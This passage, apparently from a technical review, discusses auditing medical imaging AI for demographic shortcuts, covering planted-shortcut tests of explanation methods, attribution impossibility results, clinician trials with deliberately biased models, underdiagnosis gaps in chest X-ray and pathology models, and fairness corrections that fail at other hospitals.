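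The auditor can reduce leakage by training the generator on patients matched for disease, view, machine and body build across the demographic groups. To do this, the auditor has to decide which physical differences count as part of the demographic attribute. Men have larger lungs on average, for example, so a generator that changes sex might reasonably change lung size too. Ibrahim and colleagues treat lung size as a separate variable, which would let an auditor run the test with and without a change in lung size.

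Comparing similar real patients is a way to check results from altered images without using a generator. *FairLLaVA* (2026) pairs, for instance, a woman's X-ray showing an effusion with the most similar man's X-ray that has the same label, then compares a model's performance on each. The two patients may still differ in how much fluid they have or which machine took the X-ray. But those differences have little to do with a generator's errors, so a performance gap that appears in both the real pairs and the altered images is more likely to come from the classifier.

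## Checking whether the audit would have found a shortcut

An audit that finds no shortcut is reassuring only if the same method finds shortcuts that researchers have planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-ray classifiers and tested three common types of explanation. The explanations did not reliably reveal the shortcuts to people who had not been told what to look for.

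A short calculation shows why this matters. Let π be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a shortcut, s the method's sensitivity (the share of shortcuts it detects) and f its false-alarm rate. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a shortcut becomes

π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose the prior probability of a shortcut, π, is 30% and the method's false positive rate, f, is 10%. If the method detects 90% of shortcuts, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If it detects only 20%, the probability falls to about 28%. If the detection rate, s, equals f, the probability stays at 30%, because the method is equally likely to find nothing whether or not a shortcut exists.

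### Planting shortcuts and clean controls

To measure s and f, a colleague of the auditor trains some models with a shortcut and some without. For a sex shortcut, the colleague can choose chest X-rays so that most patients with effusion are men and most without it are women. The skew should vary across models, from extreme to the level found in real collections. The colleague trains the clean models on data in which sex and effusion are unrelated. The auditor receives all the models in random order, without knowing how many are clean or which attribute the colleague used, and records a verdict on each before seeing the answers.

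Skewed data do not guarantee a shortcut, so the colleague also has to check how each model behaves. Adebayo and colleagues used marks that they could paste into an image, and defined a spurious score:

score = P(the model predicts class j once the mark is added | it predicted another class before).

Here j is the class that the mark accompanied in training. A model counted as reliant on the mark if its score was above 0.85, and as clean only if it scored below 0.1 for every mark and every class. A patient's sex can't be pasted into an X-ray as a mark can, but a balanced test set serves the same purpose. On that set, a model that has learned to associate men with effusion will miss more effusions in women and give more false alarms in men.

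Simulated images allow closer control. *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* (2023) uses SimBA, a tool that generates brain scans with a bias in a chosen part of the brain, plus versions of the same brains without it. The biases represent hypothetical groups, so the tool is better for comparing methods than for predicting how well they would detect a real sex or race shortcut. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds artificial features to CheXpert X-rays and skin photographs. It varies how strongly each feature correlates with the label in training, and balances the features across classes in the test images so that a model relying on them makes errors.

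The number of models with planted shortcuts limits how precisely the test can measure a method's sensitivity. If a method detects 10 shortcuts out of 10, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 69%. If it detects 30 out of 30, the lower end is 88%. Results for weak and strong shortcuts also need to be reported separately, because a method that finds only the strong ones can still have a good average.

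### What Adebayo and colleagues found

The researchers trained models to sort hand X-rays into five stages of bone development, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognise ten breeds of dog. As a shortcut, they planted a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background in the images. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty. They trained five copies of each model from different random starts.

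#### Saliency maps

They tested four gradient-based saliency methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. To compare two maps, they used an index of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives results for the hand X-rays, where an "ideal" map highlights only the planted mark:

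| Maps compared | Gradient, tag | Guided backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on marked images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Clean model on marked images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | not given | not given |
| Shortcut and clean models, both on unmarked images | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

In the first row, the auditor already suspects the mark and chooses images that contain it. The maps then highlighted the tag fairly well but missed the blur. The second row shows a false alarm, in which the maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the model did not use it. A bright tag on a map is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the tag.

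The third row covers an auditor who does not know about the mark and looks only at images without it. For guided backpropagation, the two models' maps were so alike that the auditor would have noticed nothing wrong. The 0.37 for plain gradients is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues take it as a failure too, but by their own scale the two maps were only weakly similar. Two clean models trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and the paper's tables do not include that comparison. In any case, a real auditor has no clean model to compare with.

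#### Concepts and training images

For the concept test, TCAV, a radiologist marked six regions of the hand that doctors use to judge bone age. When these regions were the only concepts, the scores of the shortcut models did not differ significantly from those of the clean models. When the researchers added the planted mark as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but had difficulty detecting reliance on the blur. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps. An automatic version, which cuts images into segments and treats them as concepts, isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for the stripes and blur.

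The third type of explanation ranks the training images by how much each one affected the model's error on a test image. When the test image had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images had tags too. This could alert an auditor, but only if the auditor chose a tagged test image. A common quality check is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class. This share was higher in the shortcut models, so the check could give false confidence.

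#### Two hundred people

Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and left the other group uninformed. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, told |
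|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who both knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. Among people who didn't know about possible shortcuts, SmoothGrad and TCAV each lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital would be unlikely to withdraw a model because of that rating.

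These were very strong shortcuts, and two of the three were visible. A method that misses them is unlikely to find a weaker or less visible one. The blur, which is diffuse and hard to see, is probably the closest match to a demographic signal. The comparison is not exact, because every X-ray shows a patient of some sex and race, so an auditor always has images that contain the signal.

### Replies and later tests

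*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) is a direct reply. It proposes a common scale for all types of explanation, based on how far the explanations of shortcut models diverge from those of clean models. This can show that an explanation contains information about the shortcut, but not that a person with a single model and no clean copy would notice the shortcut.

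*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) addresses the problem of choosing which image to map. The researchers added a red square to the corner of training photographs of sheep but left the test photographs unchanged. The model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A map of a test image could not reveal the cause, because the square was not in it. Their method finds the training images that influenced a prediction and maps the important pixels in those. It highlighted the square, and more strongly when more of the training images contained it. However, a red square is easy to recognise, and the same method might highlight most of the chest in an X-ray.

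Other methods search for unusual groups of images. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters a model's saliency maps so that an auditor can check whether any cluster reflects a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy with little data and very strong shortcuts, as in many medical projects. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images went against the shortcut. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) looks for outliers among explanations or among a model's internal concepts, then uses them to build a concept vector and retrieve more affected images. The researchers applied this method to four medical tasks. It can miss a signal present in every image, because such a signal does not produce outliers.

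The later work has therefore not overturned the main finding for signals that people cannot see. But in a demographic audit, the auditor usually has labels for the attribute, so only part of the audit is a search for something unknown. Probes, matched erasure and the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* all use those labels, and several have passed known-answer checks with strong shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues' result applies fully to the rest of the audit, where the auditor searches maps or concept lists for a proxy that nobody has named.

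When such a search produces a candidate, the auditor still has to test it. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) argues that a heat map is only a measurement, while an explanation is a claim about the model that could be false. In its pathology example, a second model that reads images and text scores tissue patches according to a written version of the proposed explanation. If those scores do not match the original model's outputs, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

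### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some of the problems with saliency maps are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits it gives to an image's features add up to the difference between the model's output for that image and its average output for the reference images. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties. So does Expected Gradients, which the COVID-19 study used and which averages Integrated Gradients over many references.

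The theorem also needs two conditions. Some reference images must have values of the feature outside the range the auditor is asking about, which is nearly always true. And the type of model must be flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range, as ordinary neural networks are. Under these conditions, no rule that decides from a feature's credit alone whether the model responds to that feature can guarantee better results than guessing. The lowest detection rate of any such rule, over all models that respond, cannot exceed its highest false-alarm rate, over all models that do not.

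A one-pixel example shows how this happens. The pixel has brightness 0.8, the reference image is black (brightness 0), and the auditor wants to know whether changes of up to 0.1 affect the score. Model A always gives a score of 0.5. Model B's score falls linearly from 0.5 at brightness 0 to 0.2 at brightness 0.6, then rises linearly to 0.8 at brightness 1, so it is also 0.5 at brightness 0.8. By completeness, the pixel's credit is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in both models. Yet changing the brightness from 0.7 to 0.9 raises model B's score from 0.35 to 0.65 and leaves model A's unchanged.

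An auditor therefore cannot tell whether a classifier relies on a film marker or the breast shadow from how much credit a map of this kind gives that feature. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, since a theorem about all possible models might not matter for real ones. On three collections of small everyday images, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at identifying which pixels affected the output, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. These tests concerned single pixels, so they are weaker evidence about maps averaged over a whole lung.

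The theorem leaves other kinds of evidence untouched. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, because it does not depend on distant reference images. Changing the image and running the model again answers the question directly. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the auditor tries n random values within a distance δ, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is

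1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ,

with no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and the paper's example with ten pixels needs about 20,000 runs. This supports DeGrave and colleagues' decision to swap the text markers between X-rays after the maps had pointed to them. It helps less with a demographic signal, which may involve every pixel, so the auditor has to change the image along a few chosen directions and hope that they include the right one.

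*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally accurate models, and decisive about every pair of features. If race and X-ray view are correlated, one training run may produce a network that relies more on view, and the next a network that relies more on race. An audit of one version may therefore not apply after the developer retrains the model.

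### Clinicians shown a biased model

Some regulators hope that explanations will let doctors catch a biased model that an audit has missed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

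The first two cases came without AI and gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. The next six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a planted bias. One biased model favoured pneumonia in patients over 80, as Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes. Another always predicted heart failure in patients with a BMI of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial registration on the website Syfrah. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The changes from baseline, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

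| Predictions shown | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but they almost certainly did not recover all of it.

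The researchers meant the heat maps to reveal the AI's bias by highlighting areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss of accuracy without explanations came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. Two thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

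The clinicians were treating imaginary patients in an online survey, not auditing a model, and each saw only three biased predictions. A trained auditor with thousands of images would have a better chance. Still, the study shows that a hospital cannot count on busy clinicians to notice a shortcut from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment, with 35 neurosurgeons, in which saliency maps also helped little. AI predictions raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding SmoothGrad maps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

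### Limits that remain after a successful test

Even a method that finds every planted shortcut can miss a real one if the race labels are poor. Suppose a share e₁ of the patients recorded in one group belong to the other, and a share e₀ the reverse. If these mistakes are unrelated to the model's scores,

observed gap = (1 − e₁ − e₀) × true gap.

With e₁ = 0.1 and e₀ = 0.2, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 7. Broad categories can hide a gap completely. If a model's miss rate is 8 points above average in one Asian subgroup and 8 points below average in another of the same size, the combined rate for Asian patients looks average.

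An audit can miss a real difference between groups when one of them is small. Suppose a model misses 20% of sick patients in one group and 25% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, an auditor needs about 1,100 sick patients from each group, and many collections have far fewer from minority groups. This shortage also affects the choice of audit settings. Delzer and Bender found that choosing between models or tuning a method was unreliable when validation sets had few minority examples.

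Shortcuts can also mask one another. If a model can identify sicker patients from either the portable view or the monitor wires, removing one may barely change its score because the other remains. Planting one shortcut at a time would not show whether the audit misses such pairs, so some test models should have two. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* includes such a condition, with each of the two features linked to a different class. The auditor then has to remove suspected proxies both individually and together.

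Outside auditors often cannot inspect a commercial model's features or retrain it, and published evidence is of little help. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials, and describes the subgroup analyses in the studies as limited. An auditor who receives only scores can still test part of the audit by adding a known bias to them, for example by lowering the log odds for every Black patient by 0.2, then by 0.5, and checking when the statistical test detects the change. This shows how large a shift must be for the test to detect it, but not whether the test can tell a shortcut from a real difference in disease.

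### What a negative finding must report

For a finding of "no shortcut" to count as evidence, the report needs to state:

1. **The claim.** Which version of the model, which diagnosis, which attribute and which hospital's patients the audit covers, and whether it tested for encoding, reliance or a diagnostic gap.

2. **The known-answer test.** How many planted and clean models the auditor examined, what the auditor knew beforehand, and the detections and false alarms, with confidence intervals.

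3. **The weakest shortcut the method could reliably find.** This should be in terms that matter to patients, such as a difference of 5 percentage points in missed disease, and not only as a skew in the training data.

4. **How closely the planted shortcuts resembled the suspected one.** Finding a text marker says little about finding a faint signal spread over the whole chest.

5. **The patients.** The number of sick and healthy patients in each group, where the race labels came from, how many were missing and which categories the auditor merged.

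6. **Everything the auditor tried.** This includes the methods that gave unclear results, the proxies tested singly and together, the parts of the model that were out of reach, and how much the results changed between training runs.

"The audit found no evidence of a race shortcut" meets none of these requirements. A stronger statement would be that the method detected 27 of 30 planted race shortcuts that each caused a 5-point gap in missed disease, gave 2 false alarms on 30 clean models, and found no race shortcut in the hospital's model. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from 73% to 98%, and the method could have missed a shortcut that caused a 2-point gap.

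## Measuring harm to patients and choosing a correction

Chest X-ray models miss disease more often in women and in Black, Hispanic, younger and Medicaid patients, and pathology models classify some tumours less accurately in Black patients. The size of these gaps depends on the decision threshold, how common the disease is in each group, and whether the labels are correct. Developers can often narrow a gap at the hospital that supplied the training data, but the improvement may disappear at other hospitals.

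### Disease rates, thresholds and two kinds of error

An auditor measures two error rates in each group. The miss rate is the share of sick patients whom the model clears, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. Many chest X-ray studies work with the label "no finding", for which a missed case counts as a false positive. They define the underdiagnosis rate in group g as

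P(model answers "no finding" | the patient has a finding, group g).

A made-up example shows how disease rates affect these figures. Groups 1 and 2 each have 1,000 patients, and the disease affects 400 in Group 1 and 100 in Group 2. The disease looks the same in both groups, and the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width. One model does not use the patient's group. The other infers the group from the image and adjusts each patient's estimated risk to that group's disease rate. Both flag anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 25%.

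| Errors | Model ignores the group | Model uses the group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, group 1 (400 sick) | 80 | 42 |
| Missed cases, group 2 (100 sick) | 20 | 43 |
| False alarms, group 1 (600 healthy) | 120 | 200 |
| False alarms, group 2 (900 healthy) | 180 | 61 |

The first model misses 20% of the sick patients in each group. The second model makes fewer errors of both kinds in total, but it misses 11% of the sick patients in group 1 and 43% in group 2. Different disease rates therefore don't create a gap in miss rates by themselves, but they do when the model can use the group, or a proxy for it, to estimate risk.

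Lowering the threshold from 25% to 10% would shrink the second model's gap from 32 to 17 percentage points without changing the network. It would also give 59% of the healthy patients in group 1 a false alarm.

The first model is unequal by another measure. Of the patients it clears, 14% in group 1 are sick, compared with 3% in group 2. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* points out that when disease rates differ between groups, no imperfect classifier can equalise the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of cleared patients who are sick at the same time. An auditor therefore has to decide which error matters most for the model's intended use. Missed cases usually matter most for a model that sets the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays.

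Published gaps are hard to compare because researchers set thresholds differently. Some maximise the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count correct detections, false alarms and missed cases. Others maximise Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Glocker and colleagues fixed the overall false-alarm rate at 20%. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (2026) restates their CheXpert results in terms of J. J for effusion was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups, and J for "no finding" was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women.

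A single summary like J can also hide a gap between groups. On the balanced MIMIC-CXR test set described earlier, J for effusion is 0.64 for Black patients and 0.63 for White patients, yet the model missed effusions a third more often in Black patients. The J values are similar because the false-alarm rate was lower for Black patients.

### Underdiagnosis by race, sex, age and insurance

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and a combination of all three. The combined set held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They trained each network five times from different random starts and used one threshold for all patients.

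Only the MIMIC-CXR data included race and insurance. In that dataset, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, the network wrongly cleared Hispanic women more often than White women. In CheXpert, the rate was also higher for women, and the age group with the highest rate was 20 to 40. In the NIH collection, the rates were highest among men and people over 80. The NIH hospital admits patients because it is studying their illnesses, and its test set included very few patients over 80.

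Groups with more missed cases generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random error would raise both rates, so the networks must be selectively labelling some groups as healthy. This rules out noise as the main cause, but the second model in the table above produces the same inverse pattern by using only accurate disease rates. Young people are ill less often, so a network that detects youth will give them lower scores and miss more of those who are sick.

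The insurance result may partly reflect age. The researchers excluded Medicare patients from that comparison because most are old, but Medicaid patients may still be younger than those in the remaining "other" category, which would by itself raise their underdiagnosis rate. The comparison also omits about 100,000 X-rays of people seen only in the emergency department, because the hospital's records include race and insurance only for patients who had been in intensive care.

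Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) object in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that this design cannot show whether the algorithm is biased. Groups in the data may differ in their make-up, how common disease is, and how accurately doctors and software label it. Each difference can produce a gap, and each calls for a different remedy. The test images also came from a random split of the same collections, so any bias in the training labels is also in the test labels.

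That last problem can conceal harm as well as exaggerate it. Suppose two groups each have 100 sick patients. Doctors recorded the disease in all 100 patients in the first group but in only 70 in the second, and the network learned to reproduce their records. It flags 86 patients in the first group. In the second, it flags 60 of the 70 recorded cases and none of the other 30. Measured against the records, the miss rate is 14% in both groups, but the true miss rates are 14% in the first and 40% in the second.

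Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accept that their labels may repeat doctors' mistakes, and note that nobody had checked the labelling software's accuracy in different patient groups. They also counted a patient as "no finding" if the report described every abnormality as uncertain. If radiologists hedge more often about one group, some of its sick patients will be wrongly counted as "no finding".

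The objection succeeds against the claim about cause, because most of the racial gap in "no finding" errors disappeared when Glocker and colleagues matched Black and White patients on age and disease rate, though a gap for effusion remained. It is weaker against the claim about harm, because a sick patient whom the model sends to the back of the queue waits longer whether the reason was a shortcut, a low disease rate or a badly chosen threshold. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where disease rates differ.

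### Vision-language models

Models trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports need no separate disease labels, so they might have avoided some of these errors. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), Yuzhe Yang, Yujia Liu and colleagues tested this on CheXzero, a model that compares an X-ray with sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia". They used five X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

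On 666 CheXpert images labelled directly by radiologists, CheXzero was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, three other board-certified radiologists, with AUCs of 0.917 to 0.938 for three findings. But its miss rates varied more between groups than the three radiologists' did, especially between White men and Black women. The labels did not come from text-reading software, so mistakes by such software cannot explain the result.

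The comparison has other weaknesses. If the test set resembles the full collection, only about 36 of the 666 images show Black patients, and fewer still show a Black patient with any given finding. The radiologists who set the correct answers may share habits with those who took the test, which would make the radiologists' gaps look smaller. Each radiologist chose their own trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, while the researchers set the model's threshold by Youden's J. The reported p-values go as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which a few hundred images could hardly support, probably because the analysis compared 1,000 random resamples of the same images as if they were new data.

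Of the 48 findings examined in the Spanish collection, 31 had miss rates that differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women, and 45 had miss rates that differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The most extreme gaps are unreliable. The largest sex gap, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, comes from 102 images, yet its published confidence interval is only 3.5 points wide. If half of those images showed women, sampling error alone would be at least 12 points in either direction. The pattern across dozens of findings is more convincing than any single gap.

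The researchers also tried adding the patient's group to the prompt, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

General-purpose chatbots raise a related problem because users may tell them the patient's race. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) gave 286 published radiology cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Black patients accounted for four of the ten instances in which one racial group had significantly lower accuracy. An even spread over four groups would give each two or three, so this is weak evidence that Black patients fared worst. Plain prompts produced ten significant demographic differences, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none. The models were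 given race and sex in writing, so these differences reveal little about what a model infers from an image.

### Gaps in pathology

Anurag Vaidya, Faisal Mahmood and colleagues (2024) trained models to classify pathology slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas and a European brain tumour collection, both with mostly White patients, and tested them on slides from more than 4,300 patients. According to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, the models were more accurate for White than for Black patients on all three tasks. The gap was 3.7 percentage points for identifying breast cancer subtypes, 10.9 for lung cancer subtypes, and 16 for predicting a mutation in the gene IDH1, which affects how brain tumours respond to treatment.

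Giving more weight to under-represented patients during training reduced these gaps only marginally. Features from foundation models reduced them further but did not close them. Foundation models may have helped more because they learned from a much wider range of tissue, whereas reweighting only repeats the few slides available from Black patients. Some groups in the study were small, so the exact figures are uncertain.

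In a larger December 2025 survey, Shih-Yen Lin, Kun-Hsing Yu and colleagues tested four pathology models on 20 types of cancer and found unequal performance in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, according to Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*. The models were worse at distinguishing types of lung cancer when the patient was a man or African American, and types of breast cancer when the patient was young.

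The researchers propose three causes. The training data included fewer slides from some groups. Some cancers are also rarer in certain groups, so the models had fewer examples of those cancers to learn from in those groups. The models may also have used signs of a particular mutation to identify a type of cancer, which works badly in groups where that mutation is less common.

Yu attributes the inaccuracy to models that extract demographic information and rely on patterns specific to each group, but the three causes don't require a model to do either. A model that never learned to recognise race would still do worse on a group with few training slides, or on tumours without the mutation it detects. The researchers would need an intervention such as matched erasure to show that a model relies on race.

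### What each correction removes and what it costs

*Balanced sampling* removes the correlation that makes a shortcut useful. If N patients fall into K combinations of group and diagnosis, and n of them share a patient's combination, that patient gets the weight

N / (K · n).

In the example with two groups, each sick patient in group 2 would count 5 times and each healthy one 0.56 times. Half of each weighted group would then be sick, so knowing the group would no longer help predict the disease, although the images would still reveal the group. The network may memorise the 100 sick patients because it trains on them repeatedly. Its scores also reflect a disease rate of 50%, so the developer has to rescale them before anyone reads them as risks.

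A related method, GroupDRO, trains the network to minimise the error of whichever group currently has the largest:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average error in group g. This directs effort to the worst-off group without needing to know the cause of its errors. If that group has the worst labels, however, the network will work hardest at fitting mistakes.

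*Augmentation* randomly rotates, crops or recolours the training images. A cue that changes at random, such as overall contrast, no longer reliably predicts the diagnosis. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) reports that augmentation makes models fairer and makes race harder for AI to detect. Augmentation is the easiest correction to try because it needs no demographic labels. But a change in contrast large enough to hide which scanner took the image may also hide a faint shadow in the lung, and augmentation cannot remove cues that these changes leave intact, such as the shape of the chest.

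Developers can also add artificial images to the training set. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024) includes a test on lymph-node slides from five hospitals, two of which were kept out of training. The slides differed mainly in staining, with no extreme demographic differences, so the test is better evidence that the method helps with site signatures than that it helps with racial gaps. A generator can also copy demographic correlations from its training data, as happened with the altered X-rays in an earlier section.

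*Adversarial removal* trains the shared layers to detect disease while making the patient's group harder to recognise from the features, as in Brown and colleagues' age experiment with a negative λ. When disease rates differ between groups, however, disease status itself helps predict the group. If 40% of one group and 10% of another are sick, knowing exactly who is sick predicts the group with an AUC of 0.65, so hiding the group completely would require the network to discard part of the diagnosis. A conditional version avoids this by hiding the group separately among sick and among healthy patients. Both versions still suppress signs that disease and ageing share, and, as with erasure, a more flexible classifier may still recover the group when a simple one cannot.

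*FAIR-Path*, the correction that Lin and colleagues developed, uses contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing pairs of images. Caruso describes its aim as emphasising differences between cancer types and playing down those between demographic groups. A typical contrastive loss for slide i is

L_i = −average over p of log[exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ)].

Here z is a slide's features, scaled to length 1, p runs over slides with the same cancer type, and a runs over all the other slides. The parameter τ sets how sharply the loss penalises similar features in slides of different cancer types. A developer can reduce the influence of demographics by drawing p from patients in other demographic groups.

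Suppose τ is 0.1 and a slide is compared with only two others. The first shows the same cancer in a patient of another race and has a similarity of 0.2. The second shows a different cancer in a patient of the same race and has a similarity of 0.6. The loss is about 4.0. If training changes the similarities to 0.7 and 0.1, the features group the slides by cancer instead of by race, and the loss falls to about 0.002.

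Caruso reports that FAIR-Path reduced the disparities by around 88%, while *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) gives the figure as "up to 88.5%", which would make it a best case. A relative figure does not show how large the remaining gaps are, or whether the worse-off group improved or the better-off group declined. If a tumour has different mutations in different groups, training the model to represent its slides similarly may also discard information that matters for choosing a drug. When slides come from many hospitals, only testing on hospitals excluded from training can show that the gain does not depend on recognising the laboratory.

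*Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning* (2024) applied contrastive training to radiology as well, but some gaps by sex, race and age remained.

Independent comparisons are less encouraging than the developers' own results. *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (2024) cites a benchmark in which Zong and colleagues tested ten corrections on nine medical datasets and found that none did significantly better than ordinary training. That benchmark predates FAIR-Path, and a method can fail on average while working well for one disease. Still, the benchmark is a good reason not to assume that a correction has made a model fairer just because its objective sounds fair.

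Separate thresholds for each group can equalise miss rates exactly without retraining, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several drawbacks. The hospital must know each patient's group, categories such as race have unclear boundaries, and small groups give unreliable thresholds. Covering every combination of sex, age, race and insurance in their MIMIC-CXR data would require 180 thresholds. Equalising false-positive rates as well can require randomising the decision for some patients. If the gap comes from how staff took the X-ray, a threshold for each view is simpler and does not involve race.

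### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

Yang and colleagues, whose 2024 study linked encoding to age gaps, also ran the most thorough test of whether corrections hold up on other datasets. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four diagnoses, four demographic attributes, six training methods, twelve settings and three random starts. They then tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

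On MIMIC-CXR itself, an ordinary model for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Corrections such as GroupDRO and adversarial removal could close that gap while keeping a similar AUC.

For "no finding", the fairer models had lower precision and F1 scores, and larger differences between groups in calibration (how well predicted risk matches actual risk). The correlation between the gap in error rates and the gap in calibration was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. The example with two groups shows why, because the model that ignores the group assigns everyone at the threshold a risk of 25%, although the real risk is 40% in group 1 and 10% in group 2.

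The models' accuracy on MIMIC-CXR predicted their accuracy on other collections well, but their fairness on MIMIC-CXR did not predict their fairness elsewhere well. Across the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation between fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR and on the other collections ranged from 0.98 (effusion and age) to −0.50 (collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race). In five combinations, models that were fairer on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak.

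The researchers trace these failures by splitting the gap at a new hospital into two parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in group 1's error − change in group 2's error).

One ordinary "no finding" model, trained on Stanford's CheXpert dataset, wrongly cleared women and men about equally often on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, opening a gap of about 3 points. Because the gap did not exist in the Stanford data, no correction applied at Stanford could have removed it.

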